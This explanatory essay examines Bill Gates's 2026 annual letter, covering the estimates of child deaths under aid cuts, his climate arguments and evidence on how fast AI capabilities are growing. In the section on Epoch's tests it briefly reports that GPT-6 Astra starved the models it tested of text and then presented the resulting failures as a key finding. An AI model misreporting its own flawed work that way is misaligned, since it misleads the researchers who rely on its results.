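# Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter "Optimism with Footnotes" and its arguments about AI

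## What Gates wrote in January 2026, and in what setting

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and chair of the Gates Foundation, published his annual letter, "The Year Ahead: Optimism with Footnotes", on 9 January 2026. He argues that innovation, sped up by artificial intelligence (AI), will put the world back on track within ten years and then bring an era of unprecedented progress. His "footnotes" are conditions on this forecast, framed as three questions about generosity, equality, and the disruption that AI will cause. The business magazine Fortune published the full text the same morning in *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full*, where Pringle (2026) introduced Gates as "a seasoned optimist" who had just watched the US government cancel foreign aid contracts.

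Gates starts with the figure that upset him most. About 4.8 million children under five died in 2025, some 200,000 more than the year before. It was the first such rise this century, and he blames shrinking support from rich countries. He then uses HIV to explain why he is still hopeful. A diagnosis used to mean death, but people who get treatment today can expect to live almost as long as anyone else. He concedes that budget cuts can keep the drugs from patients, but says nobody can undo their discovery.

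### The three questions

The first question is whether a world that is getting richer will give more to people in need. Gates wants governments to at least partly restore their aid budgets, and he thinks the very rich should quickly increase their giving now that there are more billionaires than ever. He helped create the Giving Pledge, in which wealthy people publicly promise to give away much of their fortune, but he says more has to happen. He planned to spend much of 2026 campaigning for children's health funding, partly through health workers, religious groups and diaspora communities.

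Next he asks whether the world will prioritize spreading innovations that improve equality. He argues that without a large global carbon tax, which he considers politically out of reach, companies have too little reason to develop cleaner technology, so governments have to help new methods reach the scale at which they become cheap. He thinks health care needs a similar push. Gates expects AI to speed up the development of treatments and give patients and clinicians good medical advice at any hour, though he admits that developers still have to make it more reliable and let doctors and nurses check and override it. He also expects AI to give poor farmers better advice on weather, prices and crop disease than the richest farmers get today, and he hopes it will fit school lessons to each pupil.

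The third question, whether people will limit the harm AI does as it accelerates, takes up only about a quarter of the letter, but understanding it requires a few terms. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are adjusted by training on data rather than written by programmers. ChatGPT and Claude are products built on such models. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI that matches people across most mental work. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring how people use it. A company that keeps a model on its own servers controls all of these. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so a user can train away its refusals and run it without the developer's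 filters and monitoring. Gates writes "open source", which strictly refers to published program code, but he is worried about models that people can download.

Gates believes there is no upper limit to how intelligent AI will become, and that missed deadlines for AGI have given people the false impression that it will never come. He names two big challenges for the next decade, the misuse of AI and its effect on jobs. On misuse, he recalls his 2015 talk on the world's unreadiness for a pandemic and writes that a non-government group designing a biological weapon with open-source AI is now a greater risk than a natural outbreak. On jobs, he estimates that AI makes software developers "at least twice as efficient". Cheaper code may create more demand for code, but he already sees disruption in that field and expects warehouse work and phone support to follow. He suggests that society could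 respond by shortening the working week or keeping AI out of some areas. He wants governments to use 2026 to prepare.

### How the argument fits together

In Gates's argument, AI is both the main reason for hope and the subject of the most far-reaching worry. He claims that AI will multiply discoveries and that discoveries last, and concludes that life could become much better. Whether it does depends on the answers to the three questions. He expects good answers because of two human capacities, which he calls "foresight and care". People can anticipate problems and prepare for them, and they can look after others beyond their own clan or country. Care is most relevant to the questions of aid and access, and foresight is most relevant to AI.

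The conclusion depends most on this last step, which has the least support. Gates supports it by saying that history is full of people who served the greater good. But his own examples count against it. Rich countries cut aid and more children died, which is a failure of care. By his account, the world also ignored his pandemic warning and suffered more from Covid than it had to, which is a failure of foresight. He can fairly reply that child deaths fell faster in the 25 years before 2025 than at any other time in history, and that people can have these abilities even if they sometimes fail to use them. He also says the hope holds "as long as we keep exercising those abilities". That condition makes the conclusion closer to a claim that progress is possible if people work for it than to a forecast. Yet earlier in the letter he forecasts, without any condition, that the world will be back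 on track within the decade.

The point about discoveries lasting also applies to those that can do harm. Nobody can take back the knowledge of how to treat HIV, a method for making a pathogen, or an open-weight model once thousands of people have copies.

### What the press picked out

Journalists mostly focused on the dangers. Fortune ran two more stories that morning. *Bill Gates warns the world is going ‘backwards’ and gives 5-year deadline* (Pringle, 2026) presented this in its headline as a deadline for avoiding a new Dark Age. Gates set no such deadline. He wrote that the next five years would be difficult, but that he did not believe the world would slide back into the Dark Ages. *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon* (Pringle, 2026) led with a risk that the letter covers in one sentence, then turned to jobs. On jobs, Pringle did include an outside view, a note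 in which the consultancy Oxford Economics doubted that firms were replacing workers with AI on any significant scale.

The Seattle technology site GeekWire opened with the claim that AI has no upper limit and treated the child deaths as a matter "outside AI", although Gates brings them up first. In *Bill Gates*, written for the trade publication eWeek, Shein (2026) singled out bad actors and the job market. Business Today's *Optimism with caveats* (2026) stressed aid, inequality and Gates's promise to give away virtually all of his fortune by 2045. InvestmentNews' *Gates* (2026) presented the letter to financial advisers as a text about AI and where capital should go. GeekWire and Pringle's bioterrorism story reported Gates's optimism but did not mention foresight and care, the reason he gives for it.

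### Before and after the letter

Gates wrote about AI both before and after the January 2026 letter. In *The Age of AI has Begun*, published in March 2023, he ranked AI with the graphical user interface (the windows and icons of a modern computer) as one of the two revolutionary technologies he had seen demonstrated. Prakash (2023) reported in *Bill Gates says the 'age of A.I. has begun'* that Gates thought AI could either reduce inequity or make it worse. His essay *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (Gates, 2026), published on 26 August 2026, called for new national and international institutions, a tax on AI use and robots, and a class of "Human Reserved" jobs. On 4 December, *My open letter to Congress about AI* proposed seven steps for the first 100 days of the new Congress.

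Between January and August, Gates's outlook on AI shifted from optimism toward pessimism. He said in an interview for Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) that the current course had "a very high chance of a net negative outcome". He told the New York Times, in an interview that also ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), that his view had changed because AI had improved far beyond his expectations and the industry was ignoring milestones that it had once said would call for more caution. *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026) quotes his letter to Congress, in which he wrote that he had always wanted technology to advance as fast as possible, but added, "With AI, my feelings are different."

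Gates told GeekWire in August that he still expects AI to do more good than harm in the poorest countries, because doctors, teachers and farm advisers are so scarce there. He also said that job losses will reach rich countries first. Asked whether he was still an optimist, he replied that he didn't think being pessimistic was helpful.

### Gates as a witness

Gates knows software well and has had early access to AI, but he has not been a reliable forecaster. OpenAI's leaders demonstrated what became ChatGPT at his house in 2022. Fortune reported in February 2026 that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, recalled Gates expecting the company to lose the first billion dollars it put into OpenAI. In August, Gates admitted to the Times that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had shocked him by being in some sense a better programmer than he is. Both errors were underestimates, so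 if his record suggests adjusting his forecasts of AI's abilities at all, it suggests raising them.

Gates's money is less tied to AI than his career at Microsoft suggests. He left the company's board in 2020. *Bill Gates Parted With Most of His Microsoft Shares* (Liverance, 2026) uses company filings to show that his own holding fell from 1.1 billion shares in 2004 to 298 million in 2014. How many he has now is unclear. Liverance explains that no filing has counted the shares of Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's former chief executive, since he left the board with less than 5% of the company, and the same would apply to Gates, who by 2014 had fewer shares than Ballmer. Most of Gates's fortune is in Cascade Investment, his private holding company, according to Nairametrics (2026), which put his net worth at $102 billion in April. Cascade's largest known holding is about 38% of Republic Services,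 a rubbish collection company, a figure that *Bill Gates Just Warned AI Will Erase Jobs* (Liverance, 2026) calculates from the latest filings. Gates has owned Republic shares since 1999, so the investment did not begin as a hedge against AI.

The trust that holds the Gates Foundation's endowment sold its last 7.7 million Microsoft shares, for about $3.2 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, so it may still have owned some when the letter came out. GeekWire noted that a separate entity manages the trust, that the sales began in late 2023, and that they do not reflect a changed view of Microsoft.

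Gates has a more direct interest in electricity. He co-founded the nuclear company TerraPower in 2008 and chairs its board, according to ESG Today's *Meta Signs Deal with Bill Gates’ TerraPower*. On 9 January, the day of the letter, TerraPower (2026) announced an agreement with Meta, the owner of Facebook and a developer of AI models, for up to eight reactors with a steady output of 2.8 gigawatts. Meta will help pay for the reactors, and the first could deliver power in 2032. TerraPower promotes its technology as a way to meet demand from data centres. Gates does not mention the company in his letter. His interest in it gives him a reason to speak favourably of AI. His warnings, and especially his later proposal to tax AI use, go against that interest, which makes them somewhat more credible than his enthusiasm.

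The foundation gives him another kind of stake. It runs pilots of AI in health care, works on making models handle African languages as well as English, and has committed $1.4 billion to farmers facing extreme weather. In September Gates announced a coalition for global AI access, which CBS News' *Bill Gates says Trump's AI views point to societal blind spot* (2026) covered. When he predicts that AI will transform clinics, farms and schools, he is partly predicting the success of his own programmes. The size of the foundation's stake in schools is uncertain, because AI-based learning is "a focus" of its education spending in Fortune's text, while GeekWire quoted the same passage as "the biggest focus". The foundation also lost a major donor in July, when Warren Buffett left it out of his annual gifts, ending a two-decade partnership, and sent nearly $6 billion in stock to his children's foundations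 instead (Revell, *Warren Buffett excludes Gates Foundation from his annual donations of Berkshire stock*, 2026).

The release of emails from Jeffrey Epstein, the late financier and sex offender, drew new attention in early 2026 to Gates's dealings with him. Gates pulled out of an AI conference in February, and on 10 June he gave a voluntary interview of nearly six hours to the House Oversight Committee. GeekWire noted that Gates faces no accusation of wrongdoing. When Axios asked whether the Epstein controversy could undercut his message on AI, he compared it to Microsoft's antitrust trial and his divorce, earlier periods when he had found it harder to speak out.

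Gates conceded to the Times that he might be a flawed messenger also because of his vast wealth and his past as Microsoft's aggressive chief executive. A federal court found in 2000 that the company had repeatedly abused its monopoly. He said in his defence that he understands the technology, no longer runs a company for profit and has spent decades working on inequality. He has also told people not to rely on men like him, writing in the August essay that the questions AI raises are too consequential to leave to "a small group of technologists" (quoted in Pringle, 2026).

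Most of what Gates argues does not depend on his character. Anyone can check counts of child deaths, employment figures or trials of AI tutors, and his acquaintances and shareholdings do not affect them. His standing matters where readers have only his word, as when he says that the AI executives he knows are all worried in private, "basically everybody but Elon", and that he has seen AI work firsthand in New Jersey schools. He also gives no source for the claim that AI at least doubles a programmer's efficiency, though researchers have since measured the effect themselves.

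## Child deaths, aid cuts and climate change

Gates opens his letter with the statistic that child deaths rose from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025. Both numbers come from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington. Gates had used them a month earlier in his foundation's yearly Goalkeepers report on global development goals. There, in *We Can't Stop at Almost*, Gates (2025) wrote that the number was "projected to rise". The letter, as Pringle quotes it, omits that qualification.

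The qualification matters because nobody had counted the deaths of 2025. In NPR's *Child deaths under age 5 will likely rise* (2025), IHME researcher Steve Lim explained that direct observations would take a few years and that many countries have no good system for tracking deaths. His team instead estimated the figure from funding.

### From aid cuts to deaths

According to the Gates Foundation's *2025 Data Sources* (2025), IHME first worked out how much health aid each country would lose, using budgets and donor announcements public by 17 October 2025. Where a donor had cut aid in general, IHME assumed that health aid would shrink in proportion. It then estimated what each country would have left to spend on health from all sources, including its own government and patients.

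The second stage uses stochastic frontier analysis to estimate how many deaths the lost spending will cause. The "frontier" is the best result a country can achieve at a given level of health spending, judging by past data. Most countries do worse than the frontier, and the researchers assume that each will continue to do worse by the same ratio. In an invented country, 60 of every 1,000 children die before they turn five, while the best achievable figure at its level of spending is 40, so its rate is 1.5 times the frontier. If a spending cut raises the best achievable figure to 44, the predicted rate becomes 66. With a million births a year, those six extra deaths per thousand come to 6,000 children.

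Lim's team looked only at the aid cuts, so Gates's explanation of the rise is an assumption of their model, not a finding. War or drug resistance may also have changed the number of deaths in 2025, but this calculation could not show it. The past data also come mostly from ordinary years, while the 2025 cuts were sudden. An abrupt stop can do more harm than a slow decline in spending, though health workers who carry on anyway can reduce that harm. The Goalkeepers report includes an account by one of them, Josephine Barasa of Kenya, who lost her job by email one afternoon in January and went back in February to do it unpaid. Lim said that predicting how particular countries would move money around was "basically an impossible task".

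Brooke Nichols of Boston University, who has made her own estimates of the effect of aid cuts but did not work on this projection, told NPR that the method looked sound and the result relatively conservative. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Child deaths under 5 believed to be rising*, the death rate is also projected to rise, from about 36 to 37 per 1,000 births, so the increase in deaths does not merely reflect more births.

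### What the United Nations counts

In March 2026 a group of United Nations agencies published an estimate that 4.9 million children died in 2024. Gates gives a figure of 4.8 million for 2025, the year in which he believes the toll rose. The two figures don't show that deaths fell, because they were produced by different methods. IHME, the source of Gates's figure, and the UN group both combine death registers, surveys and censuses, but they choose different data and fill the gaps with different statistical models. Their estimates for 2024 differ by 300,000 deaths, which is more than the whole rise Gates reports. He could still be right about the rise, since a method that undercounts by the same amount every year can measure the change correctly, but the reported change is small compared with the uncertainty about the total.

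Even the UN's own figures cannot be compared directly between editions, because for each one the group adds new surveys and censuses, revises its numbers of births, changes which countries it covers and recalculates earlier years. The joint release, the WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026), warns that the latest estimates are slightly higher than those published the year before, although child deaths are still declining. Anyone who compared the new figure for 2024 with the old edition's figure for 2023 could find a rise, even though the UN estimates that deaths fell. The proper comparison is between years within one edition. On that basis, both IHME and the UN group find a fall in every year from 2000 to 2024, so if deaths did rise in 2025, Gates is right that it was the first time this century.

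The UN figures fit his explanation less well, because the decline in child deaths began to slow in 2015, a decade before the cuts, and its pace has since fallen by more than 60 percent. Malaria is partly responsible. Deaths from it dropped steeply until 2015 and more slowly afterwards, as conflict, extreme weather, invasive mosquitoes and drug resistance hindered prevention and treatment. Gates writes that child deaths fell faster over the past 25 years than ever before, which is true of the period as a whole, but much of the rapid decline came in the first 15 years. Restoring aid to its 2024 level would therefore bring back the slow progress of 2024, and returning to the earlier pace would take more than that.

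### How far did aid fall?

The model's most important input has changed since the letter appeared in January. In summer 2025, IHME estimated that health aid would fall 21 percent that year, according to Think Global Health (2025). By December the estimate was 26.9 percent, according to a Gates Foundation press release (2025). In October 2026, IHME researchers put the 2025 fall at 12 percent, with a further 5 percent in 2026, in Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026).

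A rough calculation suggests that the revision makes the rise in child deaths doubtful, though the cuts would still have caused well over 100,000 deaths in 2025. UN IGME's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026) projects 27.3 million deaths under five from 2025 to 2030, which implies a fall of about 100,000 a year from a starting point of 4.9 million. If IHME expected a similar fall without the cuts, it must have attributed about 300,000 deaths in 2025 to them, made up of the 200,000 rise and the 100,000 fall that didn't happen. Reducing that figure in proportion to the smaller cut leaves about 134,000 deaths, or a net rise of some 30,000 after subtracting the expected fall. That is too small for any existing method to distinguish from no change. The calculation is only suggestive, because it mixes two data series and assumes that deaths change in proportion to funding.

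Other counts of aid show deeper cuts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which keeps donor governments' official aid statistics, found that aid of all kinds fell by 23.3 percent in 2025, the largest annual drop on record. OECD (2026) had projected a smaller drop. Donor governments' spending on HIV fell by 25 percent to $6.2 billion, according to KFF's *Donor Government Funding for HIV Drops by $2.1 Billion in 2025* (2026). The OECD also projects that health aid will fall by 29 to 46 percent, or $5 billion to $8 billion, between 2024 and 2026, as Menson (2026) notes in *A Child's Fifth Birthday Should Not Depend On a Foreign Budget*. Much of the disagreement with IHME comes from what each organization counts. The OECD's percentages imply a starting total of about $17 billion for health aid, while IHME's starting total is $49 billion because it also counts donors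 such as the Gates Foundation and the development banks. Some of these donors gave more in 2026 while governments gave less.

The newest projections do not show whether 2025 was a turning point. Parrou and Kraus (2026), in *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled*, write that the projections in the September 2026 Goalkeepers report show the decline "barely continuing", even after accounting for deep aid cuts. That description would fit either a one-year rise in deaths followed by slow improvement or no rise at all. Better data may also be slow to arrive, because aid helps pay for the surveys that would reveal the damage. The Center for Global Development's *We Don't Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts* calls for representative data from places in humanitarian crisis, arguing that missing evidence becomes an excuse for doing nothing.

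### Twelve million more deaths by 2045

In the letter, Gates refers readers to the 2025 Goalkeepers report for the longer-term stakes. He wrote there that a 20 percent cut in health funding could mean 12 million more child deaths by 2045. The unrounded figure is 12.5 million, and a 30 percent cut could mean 16.3 million. Over the twenty years from 2026, 12 million extra deaths would average 600,000 a year, about one-eighth of the number of child deaths in 2024.

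"More" here means more than without the cuts. Child deaths could fall every year until 2045 and the 12 million could still be correct, because they would have fallen faster otherwise. The extra deaths also don't grow in proportion to the cut. Going from 20 to 30 percent increases the cut by half but the extra deaths by less than a third. One possible reason is that IHME compares both scenarios with a future in which aid follows its earlier trend. If that trend was upward, even freezing aid would cause extra deaths.

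When the report came out, the 20 percent scenario looked optimistic. Health aid had apparently fallen by 26.9 percent in one year, and a cut of that size sustained for two decades would mean closer to 15 million deaths than 12 million. On IHME's revised figures, aid in 2026 is about 16 percent below its 2024 level, so the scenario now looks slightly too pessimistic. That may change, since major donors plan further cuts until at least 2028, according to the OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026).

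Much depends on how the governments of poor countries respond to the lost money, and IHME assumes an average response. Think Global Health reports that 49 of 54 African countries have raised their health spending. In low-income countries, government spending per person grew by an average of 8 percent a year between 2024 and 2026, but total health spending per person fell by 3 percent a year. Menson thinks the cuts raise a harder question for Africans, which is how a budget decision made thousands of miles away came to have so much power over their children's lives. Gates's first question, whether a richer world will give more, is addressed to donors and does not cover this.

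Britain cut its health aid by 37 percent in 2026 and the United States cut its by 8 percent, while Japan gave slightly more. The US Congress put forward a bill with $9.4 billion for global health, more than experts had expected, according to Think Global Health's *One Year Post-USAID, Global Health Funding Stuck in Limbo*. The same bill would have cut total foreign aid by 16 percent.

### Can a breakthrough be lost?

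Gates's hope rests partly on generosity and partly on his point about HIV drugs, that budget cuts cannot undo a discovery. This argument works for HIV because, although people die while the money is missing, a later government can start paying for the treatment again without anyone having to rediscover it.

Another essay in Gates's own Goalkeepers report shows the limit of this argument. Krystal Mwesiga Birungi, a Ugandan entomologist, remembers her little brother's convulsions from recurring malaria. Her family knew that treatment existed but could not afford it. "Nets are for rich people," her mother told her. When Birungi was 14, the Global Fund, an international body that finances the fight against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, started handing out free nets and medicines in her country. Until then, the existence of a treatment had not protected her brother.

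Some breakthroughs also become less effective over time. Mosquitoes evolve resistance to the insecticide on bed nets, and malaria parasites evolve resistance to drugs, so researchers have to keep making discoveries just to save as many people as before. Gates describes this problem in the Goalkeepers report and recommends dual-insecticide nets, which cost a little over $1 per person. He adds that funding cuts have slowed their distribution.

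Most dying children need nothing new, which is a further problem for a forecast built on innovation. Parrou and Kraus point out that rehydration salts and zinc, which treat diarrhoea, cost a few cents. Gates could answer that new inventions make delivery cheaper, and he has good examples. Countries that give the pneumococcal vaccine in two doses instead of three could save around $2 billion by 2050. In Zambia, a digital map that guided spraying teams to the worst-affected areas cut the cost of preventing each malaria case by more than 20 percent. He hopes AI advice to health workers and farmers will have a similar effect.

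In IHME's most hopeful scenario, new products save up to 13.2 million children by 2045, but this still depends on donors restoring aid to its 2024 level and health systems using the products on a large scale. The estimates of how well the products work come from the Gates Foundation's own simulations, and some are still in development, such as mosquitoes engineered to spread a gene that suppresses their own population.

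### Why Gates does not leave it to the market

The letter's second question, whether the world will spread innovations that improve equality, depends on the idea of market failure. A market fails when companies and customers act sensibly for themselves but leave society worse off than it could be. Climate change is the textbook case. A steelmaker that emits carbon dioxide does not pay for the damage, so clean steel competes with steel whose price leaves out part of its cost. Gates calls the price difference between clean and dirty products the Green Premium. A carbon tax, which he has given up on, would shrink the premium by making dirty products more expensive.

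Even a tax would only partly remove a second obstacle. New technology gets cheaper as factories make more of it, so the first buyers pay a high price while later buyers and rival firms get much of the benefit. This is why Gates turns to governments. He writes that "unless innovations reach scale, the costs won't come down", a line that Bloomberg's *Gates Warns 'Market Forces' Not Enough to Address Climate Change* (2026) quotes.

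The reasoning is economically sound but less convincing politically, because subsidies need willing governments too. Bloomberg noted that the letter came out just as President Trump was pulling the United States out of major climate organisations. Subsidies also leave polluters free to pollute. Gates stands to gain from them because he founded Breakthrough Energy Ventures, which invests in climate start-ups.

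He extends the argument to health, where the problem is different. Birungi's mother wanted a bed net, and companies knew how to make one, but she had no money. A pollution tax or its equivalent would not have helped her. Somebody had to pay for the net, so in health the second question largely comes back to the first one, about aid. The Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026) likewise warns that market forces alone will lead to AI designed for the rich.

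### The 40 percent claim and the climate memo

As evidence of progress on climate, Gates says that projected emissions have fallen by more than 40 percent. If forecasters once expected 50 billion tonnes a year in 2040 and now expect 30 billion, projected emissions have fallen by 40 percent, even if actual emissions rose every year between the two forecasts. The size of the fall also depends on how accurate the first forecast was. In *Bill Gates Shakes Up the Climate Discussion*, the political scientist Roger Pielke objects that Gates credits climate policy with making the most extreme scenarios implausible, when in Pielke's view they "were always wrong about coal". Cheaper solar and wind power have surely lowered the forecasts too, but the 40 percent figure does not separate real progress from the correction of old mistakes.

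Pielke was writing about a memo that Gates published in October 2025, which he mostly welcomed. Gates asked whether climate money was going to the right things. He wanted less attention to near-term emissions targets and more to bringing the Green Premium down to zero and finding the measures that improve the most lives for the money. He told reporters that he would choose eradicating malaria over avoiding a tenth of a degree of warming. In a passage that Fortune (2025) quotes, he predicted that some climate advocates would call him a hypocrite or see the memo as a "sneaky way" of playing down climate change.

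TIME (2025) reported that scientists protested against the memo and Trump cheered it. It also reported that many people saw the memo as a dramatic change of course, partly because Gates had cut funding for climate policy work earlier that year. Before the release, Gates had told journalists that anyone who thinks climate is unimportant wouldn't agree with the memo. The text supports him, since it says that climate change has to be solved along with malaria and malnutrition. Ten weeks after the release, he was again asking rich governments for climate policy.

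Gates's critics have a better objection than that he changed his mind. Choosing between fighting malaria and preventing a tenth of a degree of warming makes sense if money saved on one can go to the other, but the US government has recently been cutting health aid and leaving climate organisations at the same time, so little of what it saves on climate is likely to buy bed nets. The two problems also overlap, since the WHO counts climate shocks among the reasons people in Chad, Niger and Nigeria still struggle to get malaria prevention and treatment.

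## The forecast that AI will exceed human ability

Aid budgets and subsidies can only spread existing inventions, so the "new era of unprecedented progress" that Gates predicts depends on how much AI can add. He addresses this in a few sentences. He says AI will change society more than anything else people have created, and that missed deadlines for AGI create the false impression that it will never come. He sees no upper limit on how intelligent AI or how good robots will get, and he believes progress will not plateau before it exceeds human levels.

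### What Gates argues and what he asserts

Gates's remark about deadlines is logically correct. If somebody predicts AGI for 2025 and it doesn't come, it could still come later. Repeated misses are a reason to trust the forecasters less, but forecasters also underestimate AI progress. In March 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that forecasts she had made in January about AI's programming ability already felt much too conservative (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

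Gates's ranking of AI above every other invention is a forecast. He partly supports it by describing what AI could do for clinics, farms and schools and how much labour it could save, but he never compares AI with writing or electricity. He gives no reasons for his other two claims, that AI has no limit and that it will surpass people. He states the first as a fact and introduces the second with "I believe".

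The claim that there is no limit is hard to defend if taken literally. Every computer needs energy and materials, and some tasks have a best possible performance. For example, a program that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly cannot improve.

Gates's forecast doesn't depend on the claim that intelligence has no ceiling, although he writes as if the claim supported it. Skill at chess has a ceiling, because there is a perfect way to play, yet chess programs passed the best human players without reaching it. And even if intelligence has no ceiling, AI could stall below human level for decades because money, chips or ideas ran out. The forecast depends on whether progress slows before AI reaches human level, which has to be judged from evidence.

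### Measuring AI in hours of human work

The best-known measure of AI's pace comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then give the same tasks to an AI model. They fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes. The measure covers only the kinds of task in the test.

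In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the best public models at up to 27 hours and found that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

A simple calculation gives a slower rate than METR's. The horizon grew from one hour to 27 in 20 months, which is about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. At METR's rate, it would have doubled about 5.6 times and reached about 47 hours.

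The simple calculation is the less reliable of the two, because it uses only two points and METR changed the tasks between them. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The estimated horizons of existing models shifted, mainly because of the new tasks and random noise. The November update added much longer tasks. If the best model of March 2025 would have had a horizon of half an hour on these newer tasks, instead of an hour, the calculation would include one more doubling and give a doubling time of 3.5 months.

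The end point is also uncertain. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that the best models can now manage tasks that take a person about a working week. Using 40 hours instead of 27 in the calculation gives 3.8 months.

Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, even where few people tried it or nobody finished. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

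The statistician William Fithian found another problem, that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, showed that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI models than a two-minute one. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This made some of the earlier growth on METR's chart easier to achieve, but not the growth since March 2025, which is all above the easier range.

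### Problems that people had not solved

A measure based on human working time can't show much about tasks that no human has managed. Mathematics offers a better test. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. The September 2026 announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 percent for that model. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores are now too close to the maximum to tell better models apart.

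FrontierMath's problems have known answers, so AI's solutions to open problems are stronger evidence. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. It proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the blogger djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

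Nobody had written these proofs before, so they weaken a common argument for a plateau, which is that a model trained on human writing can't surpass people. In parts of mathematics, AI passed human level less than a year after Gates predicted that it would not stop short of that level.

But mathematics suits AI unusually well. Developers increasingly improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as with a proof or a program. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mostly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it might not have sped up as much in work whose results are harder to check. Progress is uneven even between these two fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports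 that the model set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

### Work without an answer key

Epoch has also tested whether AI could do the jobs of its own staff. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders held the work to the standards they apply to employees. The two leading models met 65 percent of those standards on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work if an employee had submitted it.

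The score also doesn't mean that AI has come 65 percent of the way, since the models may have met the easier standards first. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

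Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. But Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, compared with 65 percent for the October leaders. If Epoch graded both rounds alike, that is a large gain for a few weeks. The test is small and comes from one research organisation, but its staff have no reason to use tasks that are artificially easy to check, as most benchmarks do. Such tasks are those benchmarks' main weakness.

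METR's November update supports the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Here too the newest models had improved, with METR rating recent ones "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

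AI companies see the same gap in their own work. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's 27-hour estimate is for a similar success rate, but on much longer tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that such data discredit the famous charts. He compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80 percent of the time, and finds that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because he derived those estimates from models' general benchmark scores rather than direct measurements. The gap is still real, and it should lower estimates of what AI can do today. It is weaker evidence that progress has leveled off, because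 OpenAI's figure for the same kind of task doubled between March and October, from 23 to 46 percent.

Whether all this amounts to AGI depends on the definition. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, requires only that an AI match most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) concludes that Fable 5.2 "almost" qualifies. It falls short because it is still well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

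His definition leaves out the physical world, and so does nearly all the evidence above. Gates, however, makes the same forecast about robots, which have progressed more slowly. Language models could learn from the text on the internet, but there is no comparable store of data on how to grip a wet plate or climb a cluttered staircase. Robots that practise in the real world learn slowly and break things. Gates concedes part of this in the letter when he writes that AI is "not quite there yet" in warehouse work. The tests of 2026 provide little evidence of when AI will be able to do that work.

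### Will progress slow down?

The annual letter gives no reason why this trend should continue, but Gates offers one in his letter to Congress. He writes that newer models make fewer mistakes as researchers get better at making them check their own work and improve themselves. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, progress could continue even as the remaining problems become harder.

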